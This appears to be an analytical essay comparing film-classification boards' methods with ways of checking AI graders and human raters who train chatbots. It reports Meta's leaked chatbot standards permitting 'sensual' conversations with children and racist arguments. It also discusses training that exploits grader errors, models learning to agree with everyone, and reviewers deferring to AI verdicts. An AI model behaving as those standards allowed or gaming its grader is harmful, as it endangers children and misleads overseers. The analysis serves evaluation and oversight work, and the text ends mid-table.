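The survey's weakness is that people have to imagine the scene. In the 2016 survey, 19% said a film scene of "a man pushing and slapping his wife" should not be available to the public at all, and 12% said the same of adults smoking tobacco. Taken literally, the second answer would ban *Casablanca*. Of those who objected to the domestic violence scene, some may have pictured a film that treated the violence as a joke, and others a serious drama about an abusive marriage. The panels, who had watched actual scenes, thought a moderate treatment of domestic violence could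 even benefit young teenagers, especially if they watched it with a responsible adult.

The Department of Communications and the Arts found that survey respondents were more likely than the panels to choose a ban for some of the strongest content. This is weak evidence that people want stricter rules in general than they would apply to an actual film, because the two studies used different people and different items, and the panels had also discussed what they saw. A fairer test would randomly split one sample, then give one half a description of a scene and show the other half the scene itself.

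Direct experience doesn't always make people more lenient. Panel members found violence in games less disturbing when they were playing, partly because they felt in control, but they did not think the games were suitable for younger players as a result. They may have been thinking of players less able to cope than themselves.

The panels and the survey ranked content in much the same order of suitability for the young, even where they chose different categories. Descriptions may therefore be good enough for finding out which content the public considers stronger, but a board needs to show people real scenes to decide where a category should end. People need to see the whole film to judge how far context excuses a scene, or how much the scene's effect depends on what came before.

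Discussion brings out people's reasons, but it can also change their answers. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Pilot study into community attitudes to higher-level media content* describes four one-day forums held in 2011. The 58 participants watched strong material, some of it banned, and used coloured cards to show whether it offended them. They also answered questionnaires about whether the discussion had changed their minds about banning or restricting it. Most found material promoting terrorism offensive, but they disagreed about whether to ban it, so a board that wants to set a rule has to ask people about the rule itself.

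### Whose opinion counts

In the BBFC's 2018 interviews, adults who disagreed with a 15 rating mostly thought it was too low. Of the teenagers, 32% disagreed with the rating of a 15 they had seen, and most of those thought it was too high. Teenagers know better than their parents how such films affect people their age, but they also have an interest in getting into the cinema. If the board pooled the two groups, the result would depend on how many teenagers it interviewed. The board's researchers regarded parents' views as the most relevant because parents rely on the ratings most.

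People who volunteer their opinions can also differ from everyone else. The BBFC separately surveyed visitors to its website, who were mostly young men who watched a lot of films. A fifth of those who had seen the spy thriller *Red Sparrow* thought its 15 rating should have been higher, and none thought it should have been lower, though one might expect this group to want more lenient ratings. The film was not especially controversial among ordinary viewers.

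The difference was smaller in the Australian forums. Half of the participants were members of the public, and the rest were campaigners, academics and people from the industry, many with strong views on classification. The two groups reacted in broadly similar ways. However, the members of the public had also volunteered, by answering advertisements, so the forums left out people who would never apply to watch such material.

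A change in who answers a survey can look like a change in opinion. Practising members of a religion tend to favour stricter ratings, and their share of the BBFC's film-viewer sample fell from 29% in 2013 to 16% in 2018. The researchers thought this might partly explain why attitudes had become more liberal. A board could check by comparing the two rounds separately for practising members of a religion and for everyone else.

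Sometimes a board has good reason to make its sample unrepresentative. For a study of racism and discrimination on screen, the BBFC included more people from minorities than a representative sample would, because it wanted to know how such content affects people who face that discrimination. A representative group of 70 British people might include only three who are Black. However, the board could not use the same sample to learn what most of the public would accept.

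### When others call the majority's view prejudice

The Australian review proposes that the identity of the participants in a sex scene should make no difference to its rating, to stop examiners rating scenes more strictly when they involve anyone other than one man and one woman. The Classification Board replied that it already classifies all content consistently, whichever community a film represents. Even if the board is right, it would face a harder problem if most of the public wanted a difference. For example, 70% of parents might accept a kiss between a man and a woman at PG, but only 45% might accept the same kiss between two men.

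Under majority rule, the kiss between two men would get a higher rating. The argument for this is that ratings exist to help parents, and improving parents' values is not the board's job. One objection is that the board would turn parents' disapproval of gay couples into official advice and, in the higher categories, into a legal restriction.

A board that rated films by evidence of harm would treat a kiss between two men the same as one between a man and a woman, unless there was evidence that seeing the first was worse for children. But this would also undermine ratings that hardly anyone calls prejudiced, such as those for swearing, because there is little evidence of harm there too. The Classification Board supports giving evidence more weight, but warns that relying on it alone could leave audiences less protected, even from very violent content.

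Equal treatment requires the same rating for both kisses but doesn't determine which rating, so the board could satisfy it by moving both up to M. The board must also decide which differences between scenes are irrelevant. In the 2016 survey, 19% of respondents would have banned the scene of a man slapping his wife, but only 5% would have banned a scene of two men punching and kicking each other. Few people would call this difference a prejudice. There are reasons to treat the slap as worse, such as fear inside a home and the risk of making such violence seem normal, and people who disagree can examine those reasons, whereas disapproval of gay couples isn't a reason of that kind.

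The board should probably let the public decide how strict to be about kissing, but not let the rating depend on who is kissing. It could show each version to a random half of its sample and measure the gap between their answers. It could then give both kisses the PG that the public chose for the man and the woman. Pooling all the answers would be worse, because strong enough disapproval of the two men would raise the rating of both kisses. The board would be overruling the majority on this one point, and it should say so openly.

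This does not settle the review's other complaint about sexual content, that examiners judge fetishes morally. Fetishes are things people do, and some could injure a teenager who copied them, so evidence of harm matters more here. The board supports reviewing the practices that the guidelines name. In Britain, the public wanted more caution about rough sex at 12A.

### Fixed dates and continuous revision

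The BBFC's timetable gives distributors several years of stable rules, followed by a sudden change. A film with a long and fairly detailed sex scene might have received a 12A in April 2024 and a 15 in May. The evidence also gets old. Most of the interviews for the 2019 guidelines took place in June 2018, so the board was relying on opinions almost six years old by the time it replaced those guidelines in May 2024.

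The board fills some of the gap with smaller studies. BBFC's *Research* lists studies from 2020 on domestic abuse, from 2021 on strong language and discrimination, and from 2025 on sexualised content in anime.

Australia's proposed advisory council would allow more continuous input. The Classification Board opposes a standing council because it expects difficulties with representation, governance and powers, and would rather consult at regular intervals. Continuous revision would also make drift harder to detect. If the guidelines changed slightly every month, few batches of ratings would be made under the same text, so it would be hard to tell whether ratings had shifted because of the guidelines or the examiners.

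Regular consultation achieves little if the government doesn't have to act on the results. The ALRC's *Researching community standards* proposed a comprehensive review of public attitudes at least every five years. The government has commissioned plenty of research since then, but the complaints panel members made in 2015 about PG and the age threshold of 15 reappeared ten years later as the proposals for PG13 and MA16+.

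The Australian government has changed its rules on a single issue. Australian Classification's *New mandatory minimum classifications for gambling games content* explains that the 2023 guidelines for games require at least an M for paid loot boxes, which are purchases with a random reward, and an R18+ for simulated gambling. The government cited public concern and emerging evidence of harm. A board could schedule general revisions in advance and allow urgent changes to single rules in between. It would need to record when each change took effect so that it could still compare ratings made under the same text.

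### Public input on AI models

AI developers have begun to consult the public too. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans how a chatbot should behave. The experiment was called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own, and they contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. The researchers kept statements that had support across different groups of voters and turned them into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model applies during training. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written.

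The researchers then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the company's. The two did about equally well on tests of language and maths, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test that covers nine social categories, including age, religion and disability. The public's input therefore had a measurable but limited effect. A film board could run a similar test by having separate teams rate the same films under the old and new guidelines.

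The method had two weaknesses for contested categories. The researchers selected statements with broad support, which left out many of the questions on which the groups disagreed. People also voted on general statements rather than on the model's answers, and people who agree that a chatbot should be impartial can still disagree about which of two answers on abortion is impartial.

OpenAI's 2025 exercise was more like showing people clips. More than 1,000 people around the world ranked alternative answers to the same requests and explained their choices. The company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found the two mostly agreed. Where they didn't, it revised some of the wording but did not adopt every change the responses suggested.

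The consultation directly changed a document. It also changed OpenAI's models only if training made them follow the new wording. To measure that, the company would have to train two models that differ only in the text they follow, as Anthropic did. It could then ask a new sample of people to choose between the models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. If they had no preference, the consultation might have improved the document without making a difference users would notice.

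## Handing the work to industry, questionnaires and AI

Somebody has to apply a board's guidelines to every new title. Australia's board had the equivalent of 4.6 full-time members in 2024–25 and made 829 decisions, including ratings for 632 films. That year, according to the Australian Classification Board, tools and industry examiners made 404,831 decisions, nearly 500 for each of the board's own.

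A classification tool is a questionnaire or program that turns information about a work into a rating and a line of content advice, such as "Mild themes and coarse language". One such tool, a questionnaire for online and mobile games, produced 394,619 of the decisions. Tools for streamed films and series, run by Netflix, Amazon and Spherex, a company that rates films for clients, produced another 7,254. Accredited classifiers, who are examiners outside the board who have taken a course and passed an exam, made the remaining 2,958. They may classify any work that is unlikely to be rated X18+ or banned.

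The board can revoke these decisions and substitute its own. By law, a tool's decision counts as the board's, even if no member has seen the work, but an accredited classifier's decision does not. The classifier has seven days to object before the board revokes a decision.

The raw totals exaggerate how far the board has withdrawn. In its 2026 submission to the government, the Classification Board said it had classified more than 80% of the 20 most successful cinema releases of 2025. Many of the titles that industry now classifies had no rating before. In 2014–15 the board made only 514 commercial decisions about games, according to the Department of Communications and the Arts' *Evaluation of the IARC pilot* (2016), while online shops offered hundreds of thousands of unclassified ones, most of which would have stayed unrated without a questionnaire.

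### Half a million games

The questionnaire belongs to the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), a group of ratings bodies from North America, Europe, Brazil and Australia. A developer who wants to sell a game in a participating online shop answers multiple-choice questions about its content. The tool then turns the answers into ratings as Kijkwijzer's questionnaire does, but with a different set of rules for each member, so the same answers might produce a PG in Australia and a 12 in Europe.

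Australia tried it out from July 2015 to June 2016. To test its accuracy, an official downloaded and played 432 games and recommended a rating for each to the board's director, who could accept it or choose another. The official picked games at random but took roughly equal numbers from each category, because a simple random sample would have contained very few games in the rarer categories. The department then weighted the results by how common each category was.

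Weighting can greatly change the estimated error rate. Suppose a tool rates 9,000 games G and 1,000 games R18+, and an official checks 100 of each. If five of the G ratings checked and 40 of the R18+ ratings checked are wrong, the error rate in the sample is 22.5%. But the full collection has nine times as many G games as R18+ games, so its estimated error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40%, or 8.5%.

After weighting, the tool put about 81% of games in the same category as the board. Officials found only three games where an undeclared element would have raised the rating, although they had worried that developers would hide strong content to get a lower one. Developers were much more likely to exaggerate. The developer of *Whack a Mole* reported blood and gore that the official could not find. *Train War Sniper 3D* got an R18+ because its developer declared a high level of gore, and the board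 lowered it to M. The department suggested caution and differences of language and culture as possible reasons, but few developers replied when it asked.

Part of the problem was the wording. Developers tended to say yes to "blood and gore" if a game showed even a few spots of blood, so the department proposed a clearer explanation, much as the Dutch designers had added examples to define a serious injury. Advertising was harder to fix. Many games show advertisements for other games, and these advertisements can change each time somebody plays. A harmless puzzle game went up from G to M because it showed an advertisement for a casino game during the check, although its developer may have had no way of knowing which advertisement would appear.

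The department also treated the small number of complaints, five about 496,311 decisions, as a sign that consumers were satisfied. If 19% of the ratings differed from the board's, about 94,000 games were in a different category, or roughly 19,000 for every complaint. In the department's own survey, only 19% of people had heard of the tool.

The most serious complaint concerned *Survival Island: Australia Story*, which the tool had rated MA15+. Newspapers reported that the game involved killing Indigenous Australians, and Google removed it from its shop before officials could obtain a copy. The officials checked 29 other games by the same developer and found five ratings too strict and none too lenient. The department praised Google's quick response, but the removal meant nobody at the board could say whether the game's rating had been right.

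### Validating the Netflix tool

Netflix wanted to rate its Australian catalogue with its own program, and the government tested the program before approving it for permanent use. Australian Classification's *Report on the Pilot of the Netflix Classification Tool* (2018) describes a two-phase trial, similar to tuning a model on one set of data and testing it on another.

From December 2016 to October 2017, officials checked 119 titles to find out where the tool went wrong. They chose most of these titles deliberately, usually to test whether the latest correction had worked. Netflix adjusted the tool after each round. Once both sides thought the tool was ready, officials drew 127 titles at random from the 473 it had rated in the last weeks of 2017. The board also asked for checks on six other titles, including the second season of *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a teenager's suicide. Officials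 left those six out of the results to keep the sample random.

In the test phase, the tool gave 117 titles the same rating as the board. It rated five titles one category too high and another five one category too low, and was never off by more than one category. A rating that was too high could count as "broadly consistent" with the board's if the film was a borderline case, but a rating that was too low always failed. The content advice also had to come from an agreed list and describe something in the film. By these criteria, 96% of the ratings were acceptable, and 93% of the decisions were broadly consistent once the advice was included.

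Australian Classification justified the uneven treatment by saying that a rating that is too low would not protect viewers adequately. That is a sensible priority for a system meant to protect children, but it means a tool's score can improve without its ratings becoming more accurate. Suppose 20 films in a sample of 100 are on the border between M and MA15+, and the board would put ten in each category. One tool gets half of each group right, so five of its ratings are too high and five too low. Another rates all 20 MA15+, so ten are too high. Both tools make ten mistakes, but the first scores 95% and the second 100%.

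The average also hides that four of the tool's five lenient mistakes were on the boundary between M, which is advisory, and MA15+, which is a legal age limit, where mistakes mattered most. The published list shows that the board would have rated 35 titles MA15+. The tool rated four of those M, so it was too lenient for 11% of them, compared with 4% of the whole sample. With only 35 titles, the 11% is rough, but a parent of a thirteen-year-old would probably find it more useful than the 96%.

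The minister approved the tool in October 2018, and the board then viewed a random sample of 66 titles that the tool had rated that year. Australian Classification's *Monitoring program for the Netflix Classification Tool 2018–19* (2019) reports that 94% of the ratings were acceptable and 89% of the decisions were broadly consistent, close to the results of the trial. It suggests that the fall in broadly consistent decisions, from 93% in the trial, may be due to the smaller sample.

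Exact agreement on the ratings had fallen much further, from 92% to 74%. If the underlying rate of agreement had not changed, a gap that large between two random samples of this size would arise by chance only about once in a thousand tries. The consistency figure hardly moved because most of the new mistakes were ratings that were too high, which usually still met the criteria. The tool rated 13 of the 66 titles too high and four too low, and 12 of the 13 high ratings passed.

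Some of them do not look like borderline cases. The tool gave a PG to a season of *David Attenborough's Natural Curiosities* because of "predatory animal behaviour". The board gave it a G with the advice "General", which it uses when there is nothing worth warning about. The tool made the same kind of mistake with two other wildlife programmes. A human examiner might be too strict about one hunting scene and more relaxed about the next, but a program with a badly set rule will repeat the mistake in every such scene. Repeated mistakes do more damage across a catalogue, but they are easier to spot in a random sample, and Netflix can correct them all by changing one rule.

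### Why the later checks look worse

In 2024–25, the board revoked most of the industry decisions that it or its delegates examined in detail:

| | Decisions | Checked | Revoked | Rating changed | Only advice changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IARC | 394,619 | 4,621 | 3,841 (83%) | 2,192 | 1,649 |
| Netflix | 2,237 | 46 | 32 (70%) | 10 | 22 |
| Accredited classifiers | 2,958 | 79 | 49 (62%) | 27 | 22 |
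| Spherex | 1,110 | 19 | 11 (58%) | 4 | 7 |
| Amazon | 3,907 | 22 | 7 (32%) | 5 | 2 |

Netflix's tool was 93% consistent in 2017, and the board revoked 70% of the tool's decisions that it checked in 2024–25. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that the tool collapsed.

The board can revoke a decision because the rating was wrong or because it would have worded the content advice differently. The second reason applied to 22 of the 32 Netflix titles. The changes in wording can be tiny. In the 2018 sample, the board revoked the decision on the film *Dukhtar* and changed the advice from "Violence Mature Themes" to "Mature themes and violence". For *Papa the Great*, the tool and the board produced exactly the same two phrases, but the board let the decision stand.

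The board also did not choose these titles at random. It looked quickly at the tools' decisions and examined one thoroughly if the rating seemed wrong, there had been complaints or media interest, or the content was of particular public concern. For games, it left most of the checking to officials it had trained, who took part in an international programme that concentrated on first-person shooters, gore and simulated gambling.

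The share of mistakes among suspicious titles is a poor guide to the share among all titles. Suppose a tool rates 10,000 films and gets 500 wrong, an error rate of 5%. Checkers examine the 100 most suspicious titles and find that 60 are wrong. If they learn to pick their targets better, they may find 80 the next year, which would raise the revocation rate although the tool has not changed. If the tool improves and makes only 250 mistakes, there are still plenty to find, so the checkers may again find 60 and the revocation rate would stay the same.

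Targeting is an obvious explanation for the high revocation rates, but the 2018 sample casts doubt on it. That sample was random, and the board revoked 80% of the decisions in it. The Netflix figures from the two years are remarkably similar:

| | Random sample, 2018 | Targeted checks, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Titles checked | 66 | 46 |
| Decisions revoked | 80% | 70% |
| Tool's rating too high | 20% | 17% |
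| Tool's rating too low | 6% | 4% |
| Only the advice changed | 55% | 48% |

Most of the apparent decline since 2017 therefore comes from counting every change of advice as a failure. The similarity also makes it unclear whether targeting suspicious titles helped. If the tool was as accurate in 2024–25 as in 2018, the board found no more wrong ratings this way than it would have found by choosing titles at random. It is also possible that the tool has improved and the targeting works well, but nobody can tell which explanation is right without a recent random sample.

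The results for games are different. In the trial, developers mostly made their games sound stronger than they were. In 2024–25, 1,892 of the 3,841 revocations raised a game's rating and only 300 lowered it. Developers may have become less careful, but officials were also targeting the kinds of games where a lenient rating was likely and would do the most harm. The rules had also become stricter in September 2024, when simulated gambling began to require an R18+.

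Differences in advice also explain part of the games figure. During the IARC trial, the board wanted different advice for about two-thirds of the random games whose ratings it accepted. If that share held for the whole collection, a random check would have led to changes for roughly 73% of games: the 19% with the wrong rating and two-thirds of the remaining 81%. The 83% revocation rate is less alarming compared with that figure, but the 1,892 lenient ratings were still wrong.

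For the other systems, the checks give only a minimum number of errors. In the board's view, at least ten of Netflix's 2,237 ratings (0.4%) were wrong. The true figure could be many times higher, depending on how many mistakes the quick check missed. The board knows even less about Amazon's tool, which came into use in September 2024 and was soon rating more titles than Netflix's. The board examined only 22 of those titles in detail, and four of the five ratings it changed had been too low.

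### What a random sample would add

The board and its delegates have good reason to target their checks, because a targeted check is much more likely to correct a rating that could upset a child, and a random sample of games would be mostly harmless puzzles. But the board also needs to estimate how often each system is wrong, partly to decide which ones it can trust with more work.

It could estimate an error rate without much more effort. In 2024–25 it made 166 detailed checks on the film tools and accredited classifiers. If it had checked another 150 of their 10,212 decisions, chosen at random, and found 15 wrong ratings, it could have estimated an error rate of about 10%, give or take five percentage points. It could sample more titles from the stricter categories, as the IARC trial did, provided it weighted the results afterwards. It should also report ratings that were too high, ratings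 that were too low and changes of advice separately, because showing a child a film that is too strong for her is a different problem from giving a parent clumsily worded advice.

Companies can reuse a television broadcaster's rating for a film or series that they release in another form, and the board can't revoke these reused ratings. The separate Review Board can review them, but it reviewed none in 2024–25. The number of reused ratings reported to the government rose from 21 to 1,299 that year, mainly because Warner Bros. Discovery used them to launch its streaming service HBO Max in Australia.

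In its submission, the board opposed the 2025 review's proposal to make industry classification the default. It wants companies to choose freely between a tool, an accredited classifier and the board itself, and would accept wider use of tools with suitable checks. The Classification Board's *2026/27 Corporate Plan on a Page* lists "inconsistent industry self-classification" among its concerns. The board has a financial interest in the outcome, because its fee income falls when companies classify their own titles, but its concern is reasonable. Random audits would help both sides, because a company with an accurate tool could show that it is accurate.

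### Reviewing what the AI flags

In Britain, by contrast, the BBFC used AI for the first time to help classify HBO Max's whole catalogue before the service opened there in March 2026. A purpose-built tool flagged scenes, which people reviewed before deciding the ratings. The project took six months and did work that would have taken one person an estimated 1,570 working days, or more than six years.

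The BBFC also lets streaming companies produce their own ratings. Its arrangement with Netflix was five years old in 2025, and Amazon's Prime Video moved to self-rating that year after a trial. With HBO Max, the board's reviewers still made the final decision. This is an important safeguard, but how much it protects viewers depends on what the reviewers saw.

A reviewer who watches only the scenes that the tool flags can easily correct a false alarm, such as ketchup flagged as blood, but she cannot correct a miss because she never sees the scene. Her review therefore removes many of the mistakes that would make ratings too strict but leaves most of those that would make them too lenient, unless the developers set the tool to flag anything remotely doubtful.

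How much a missed scene matters depends on the film. Suppose the tool catches 95% of the scenes that could affect a rating. In a war film with ten battles of similar strength, it will miss at least one about 40% of the time, but the others will usually lead the reviewer to the right category. In a gentle family drama with one disturbing suicide scene, it has a 5% chance of missing the only scene that matters. A tool can therefore have a very good record on violent films and still miss the deciding scene in a film that parents expect to be mild.

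Some content is not in any single scene. Like the Dutch questionnaire, a tool might miss the husband who terrorises his wife without touching her. Context can also make a scene milder, so a reviewer who saw only the two outbursts in *The King's Speech* could easily be too strict.

The board could measure these problems by having people watch a random sample of titles from beginning to end, without seeing the flags or the proposed rating. It could then count the important scenes the tool missed and the ratings that changed from those proposed. Checking more of the flagged scenes, however carefully, would not help because the tool has already selected them.

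### Checking AI graders

AI developers can test a grader in the same ways. The recent safety studies reported fairly high average agreement between graders and people, but the Netflix trial shows how much an average can leave out. A developer also needs to know whether the grader is more often too strict or too lenient, and how often it misses answers that people consider seriously harmful.

If a developer checks only that a grader never passes a dangerous answer, and not how many harmless answers it fails, a grader that fails every answer mentioning an overdose could get a perfect score. A model trained on its verdicts would then learn not to tell a nurse the maximum dose of a painkiller. Netflix's tool made the same kind of mistake when it mislabelled an Attenborough wildlife series, but the consequences are worse in training because the grader's mistakes change what the model will say.

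The grader also needs separate test data. If a developer rewrites its instructions until it agrees with people on 119 disputed answers, those answers can no longer show how well it will do on new ones. The developer needs a second set, chosen at random from the outputs the grader will judge, and a later sample, because the outputs change as training continues. Netflix's tool did well in its trial, but its exact agreement with the board was 18 percentage points lower in the following year's sample.

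### Do people defer to the machine?

A change in who did the checking could also explain that drop. In the trial, officials watched each title and sent the board a detailed report with a recommended rating. Board members could watch the title too, but did not have to. For the 2018 sample, board members watched every title themselves and disagreed with the tool's rating about a quarter of the time, compared with 8% in the trial.

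People given a proposed answer and a report may change the answer only if they find a reason to, while people who watch the whole film have to form their own opinion. The Australian figures are consistent with this deference but can't prove it, because the officials in the trial were supposed to make independent recommendations, the titles were different, and the tool or the board's standard could have changed in between.

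Checkers can also be biased against a machine. An official who knows that a game was listed because it looked suspicious may expect to find a mistake and change a rating she would have accepted in a random sample. This bias could have inflated some of the revocation figures for 2024–25.

A developer can measure deference directly by giving the same outputs to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers and showing the grader's verdict to only one of them. Suppose there are 200 outputs, and a panel has already established that the grader is right about 160 and wrong about 40. These might be the results:

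| | Reviewers who don't see the verdict | Reviewers who see it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes where the grader was right | 16 | 4 |
| Mistakes where the grader was wrong | 6 | 16 |
| All mistakes | 22 | 20 |

The developer is paying the reviewers to catch the grader's mistakes, and those who saw the verdict missed 16 of the 40, while the others missed six. The developer would not see this in the reviewers' overall accuracy, which is slightly higher when the verdict is shown because it prevents some careless errors on easy items. The rate of agreement with the grader would be even more misleading, since reviewers who defer to the grader agree with it more often.

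This is harder to test in disputed cases, because the panel's answer may be disputable too. If reviewers are evenly divided over whether a joke about illness is disrespectful, and three-quarters call it disrespectful after seeing that the grader did, no one has made an obvious mistake. But seeing the grader's answer has changed some of their opinions, so the developer can no longer use their agreement as evidence that people share its standard.

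One remedy is to have reviewers record their own verdict before they see the grader's, as American film examiners do before they discuss a film. The developer can then count how often reviewers change their minds and in which direction. This takes longer than approving a proposed answer, so it uses up some of the time the grader saved. A developer who doesn't have time to do this for every output could do it for a random tenth, without telling reviewers in advance which outputs the grader has already judged.

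## Applying the boards' methods to raters who train AI

In October 2025 Meta announced that the film rating PG-13 would guide what teenagers see on Instagram. Its AI chatbots were also not to give teenagers answers that would feel "out of place in a PG-13 movie", according to the original wording quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Instagram Says It's Limiting Teens to PG-13 Content*. An advantage of the label was that parents already knew it. But Meta had not contacted the Motion Picture Association, which owns the label, beforehand, and the association objected the same day.

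### PG-13 without a ratings board

Two weeks later the association sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter that called the comparison "literally false and highly misleading", according to Engadget's *Meta will "substantially reduce" describing Instagram teen accounts as PG-13*. The association's lawyer, quoted in Finnegan's *How Instagram’s ‘PG-13’ Branding for Teens Unraveled* (2026), argued that parents unhappy with Meta's automated sorting would doubt the film ratings too. Meta replied that it had never claimed the association's board would assess Instagram content.

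In December Meta changed "guided by PG-13" to "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+". Meta and the Motion Picture Association settled on 31 March 2026, according to the association's *Meta Agrees to MPA's Limits on "PG-13" References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026). Meta agreed to use the term "PG-13" much less and to add a disclaimer that the association does not rate or endorse anything on Instagram, and that Meta's moderation is "not the same as a movie ratings board". The settings did not change. When Meta extended them to Asia Pacific, its *Instagram Teen Accounts in APAC Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings* (2026) repeated that AI answers should not feel out of place in a film for ages 13 and over.

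Techdirt's *Meta Caves To The MPAA Over Instagram’s Use Of ‘PG-13’* considered the dispute silly from the start, because parents know roughly what PG-13 means and Meta was borrowing that familiarity. That is a fair defence of the label as a rough guide, but Meta borrowed the criteria without the procedure used to rate films. A film gets a PG-13 only after a group of parents has watched all of it and voted, and the distributor can appeal.

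The procedure matters most when people disagree. In a separate dispute, young testers flagged 61 posts that Instagram had shown to teenagers' accounts. Meta told the Star Tribune that the testers were biased and that some of the posts were consistent with "humor from a PG-13 film". The board would have settled such a dispute over a real film, but only Meta, one of the parties, was in a position to settle this one.

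The association also insisted that AI could not replicate its human method, according to TheWrap's *MPA Sends Meta Cease-and-Desist Letter Over Using ‘PG-13’*. That claim is probably too strong, since Netflix's program did well in its Australian trial. But people know how well it did because officials checked its ratings and published the results. Meta's announcement does not compare its sorting with film examiners' decisions.

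The criteria are also hard to apply to a chat. The usual American limit of one f-word at PG-13 covers a whole film, and a chat has no obvious equivalent unit. If the limit applies to each reply, a chatbot could swear in 100 replies without breaking it. If it applies to each conversation, a teenager can reset the count by opening a new one. If it applies to everything the chatbot tells her, one swear word in March would rule out another in November. Counting words would also miss a flirtation that builds over three weeks, and no single reply in it might look odd in a film.

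Australian parents have a further problem because Australia, one of the first four countries to get the new settings, has no film category for age 13. PG13 is still only a proposal there.

### Meta's internal standards

People who train chatbots need more guidance than a comparison with films provides. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It defined which chatbot behaviour Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training its AI products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document, according to the Reuters story carried by Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

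Much of it was well drafted. Like the Dutch questionnaire, it gave examples on both sides of a line. If a user asked for a picture of "kids fighting", the chatbot could show a boy punching a girl, but not one small girl impaling another. It could show a man threatening a woman with a chainsaw, but not attacking her with it.

The standards were just as specific in allowing chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, as long as the chatbots did not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also let a chatbot argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, despite their general ban on hate speech.

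Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages on romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said those examples were erroneous and contradicted company policies against sexualising children, but conceded that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters had asked about, and it declined to share the revised document. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on crime, announced an investigation and told Meta to preserve its records.

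Stone's explanation may be right, because people who approve 200 pages don't necessarily consider every example. But two contractors who followed the document would both have marked such a conversation acceptable. An auditor who compared their labels with the text would have found them correct, and anchor items would have shown a steady standard. Checks on raters can't reveal a bad guideline that everybody applies properly. An appeals committee was free to question the board's rule in the R18 case, whereas Meta's rule changed because somebody leaked the document to journalists.

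The programmer Simon Willison (2025) understood why the document was confidential but found the confidentiality frustrating, because such documents are some of the best evidence of how a chatbot can be expected to behave. A developer has a reason to keep private exactly which questions about explosives its raters consider harmless, because people could use the list to get around the limits, but that reason doesn't apply to a rule about flirting with children.

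### Where the comparison fails

Film examiners watch the same finished version that cinemas show. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so its raters can only read a sample. Suppose one in every 10,000 answers is seriously harmful. Raters who read 20,000 answers a week will see about two harmful ones. If the chatbot gives 100 million answers a day, its users will get about 10,000 harmful ones daily.

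Anyone can check a film board's work by watching the film, and can complain if the rating doesn't match it. Raters' guidelines and labels are mostly private, and so are people's conversations with the AI. Meta now lets parents supervise teenagers' use of its AI app, but *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that parents see only the topics, not the conversations. There is a good reason for this, since a fifteen-year-old may want to ask about her body without her father reading the conversation. But a parent who sees only the topic "relationships" can't tell whether the chatbot kept to Meta's standard.

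Film boards judge other people's work, whereas an AI developer usually writes the standard, pays the raters and sells the product. If its standard is too lenient, it is excusing its own output. Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar quoted in Stanford Law School's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), distinguishes between a platform that lets users post troubling material and one that produces it. Dutch coders are the closest parallel to AI raters because they classify their own employers' films, but NICAM writes their questionnaire and a public regulator oversees NICAM.

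When a board misjudges one film, the ratings of other films stay the same, but a model can carry a rater's mistake over to requests that no rater saw. For example, raters might reward answers that comfort grieving users by agreeing with everything they say. The model could learn to comfort grieving people, or to agree with everybody, including someone with a bad business plan. Which of these it learns depends on the rest of the training data, and a handful of bad labels may make no visible difference. Netflix could fix its program's strictness about wildlife by changing one rule, but a trained model has no single rule that makes it agree with everybody.

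Finally, training is much more likely than a studio to find weaknesses in the standard. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 1% of unacceptable work. If the mistakes are independent, a studio that submits three unacceptable versions of a film has about a 3% chance of getting at least one passed, while a model that produces 1,000 different unacceptable answers is almost certain to. Training then reinforces the answer that was wrongly passed.

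### A project with 20,000 judgements a week

A developer can still use the boards' methods if it adapts them. In an invented example, 100 raters each label 200 chatbot answers a week, 20,000 in total, as respectful or disrespectful under written guidelines. The developer takes the answers from the latest version of the model, because labels on old answers would not show what the model has since learned in training.

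**Rating some answers twice.** A second rater judges 2,000 randomly chosen answers without seeing the first verdict. If the pairs agree on 85%, the margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a fall to 80% the following week would almost certainly be real. The figures for individual raters are much less precise, because each rater shares only about 40 answers a week with someone else, which gives a margin of about 11 points. A rater who agrees with colleagues only 75% of the time may have had an unlucky week, so the developer should wait for a month's figures before retraining her. It should calculate kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, as well as raw agreement.

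Agreement that rises for no obvious reason is the warning sign for this check. The raters may have improved, but they may also be comparing notes, asking the same AI model for the answer, or choosing "respectful" whenever they are unsure.

**Auditing at random.** Experienced auditors label 400 of the week's answers themselves, without seeing the raters' labels. If the raters' labels match on 360, their accuracy is 90%, and the margin of error is

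1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) ≈ 0.029

or about three percentage points. True accuracy is therefore probably between 87% and 93%, so between 1,400 and 2,600 of the week's labels are wrong. A result of 88% the next week would mean little by itself, but four weeks of audits together bring the margin down to about 1.5 points. The developer should also count lenient and strict mistakes separately.

An audit of this size is too small to find rare but serious mistakes. Even if the auditors found no case of a rater passing, say, a threat, the true rate could be as high as 0.75%, or 150 answers a week. The developer needs a separate, targeted check for these mistakes, and should keep its results out of the accuracy figure.

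The audit is failing if the auditors can't agree with each other. If two of them label the same 100 answers and disagree about 15, they are no more consistent than the raters, and a rater's score depends partly on which auditor checked her work.

**Re-rating anchor items.** Every month, the developer mixes 200 stored answers into the raters' normal work. Half originally counted as respectful and half as disrespectful. These are one month's results:

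| Original label | Respectful now | Disrespectful now |
|---|---|---|
| Respectful | 92 | 8 |
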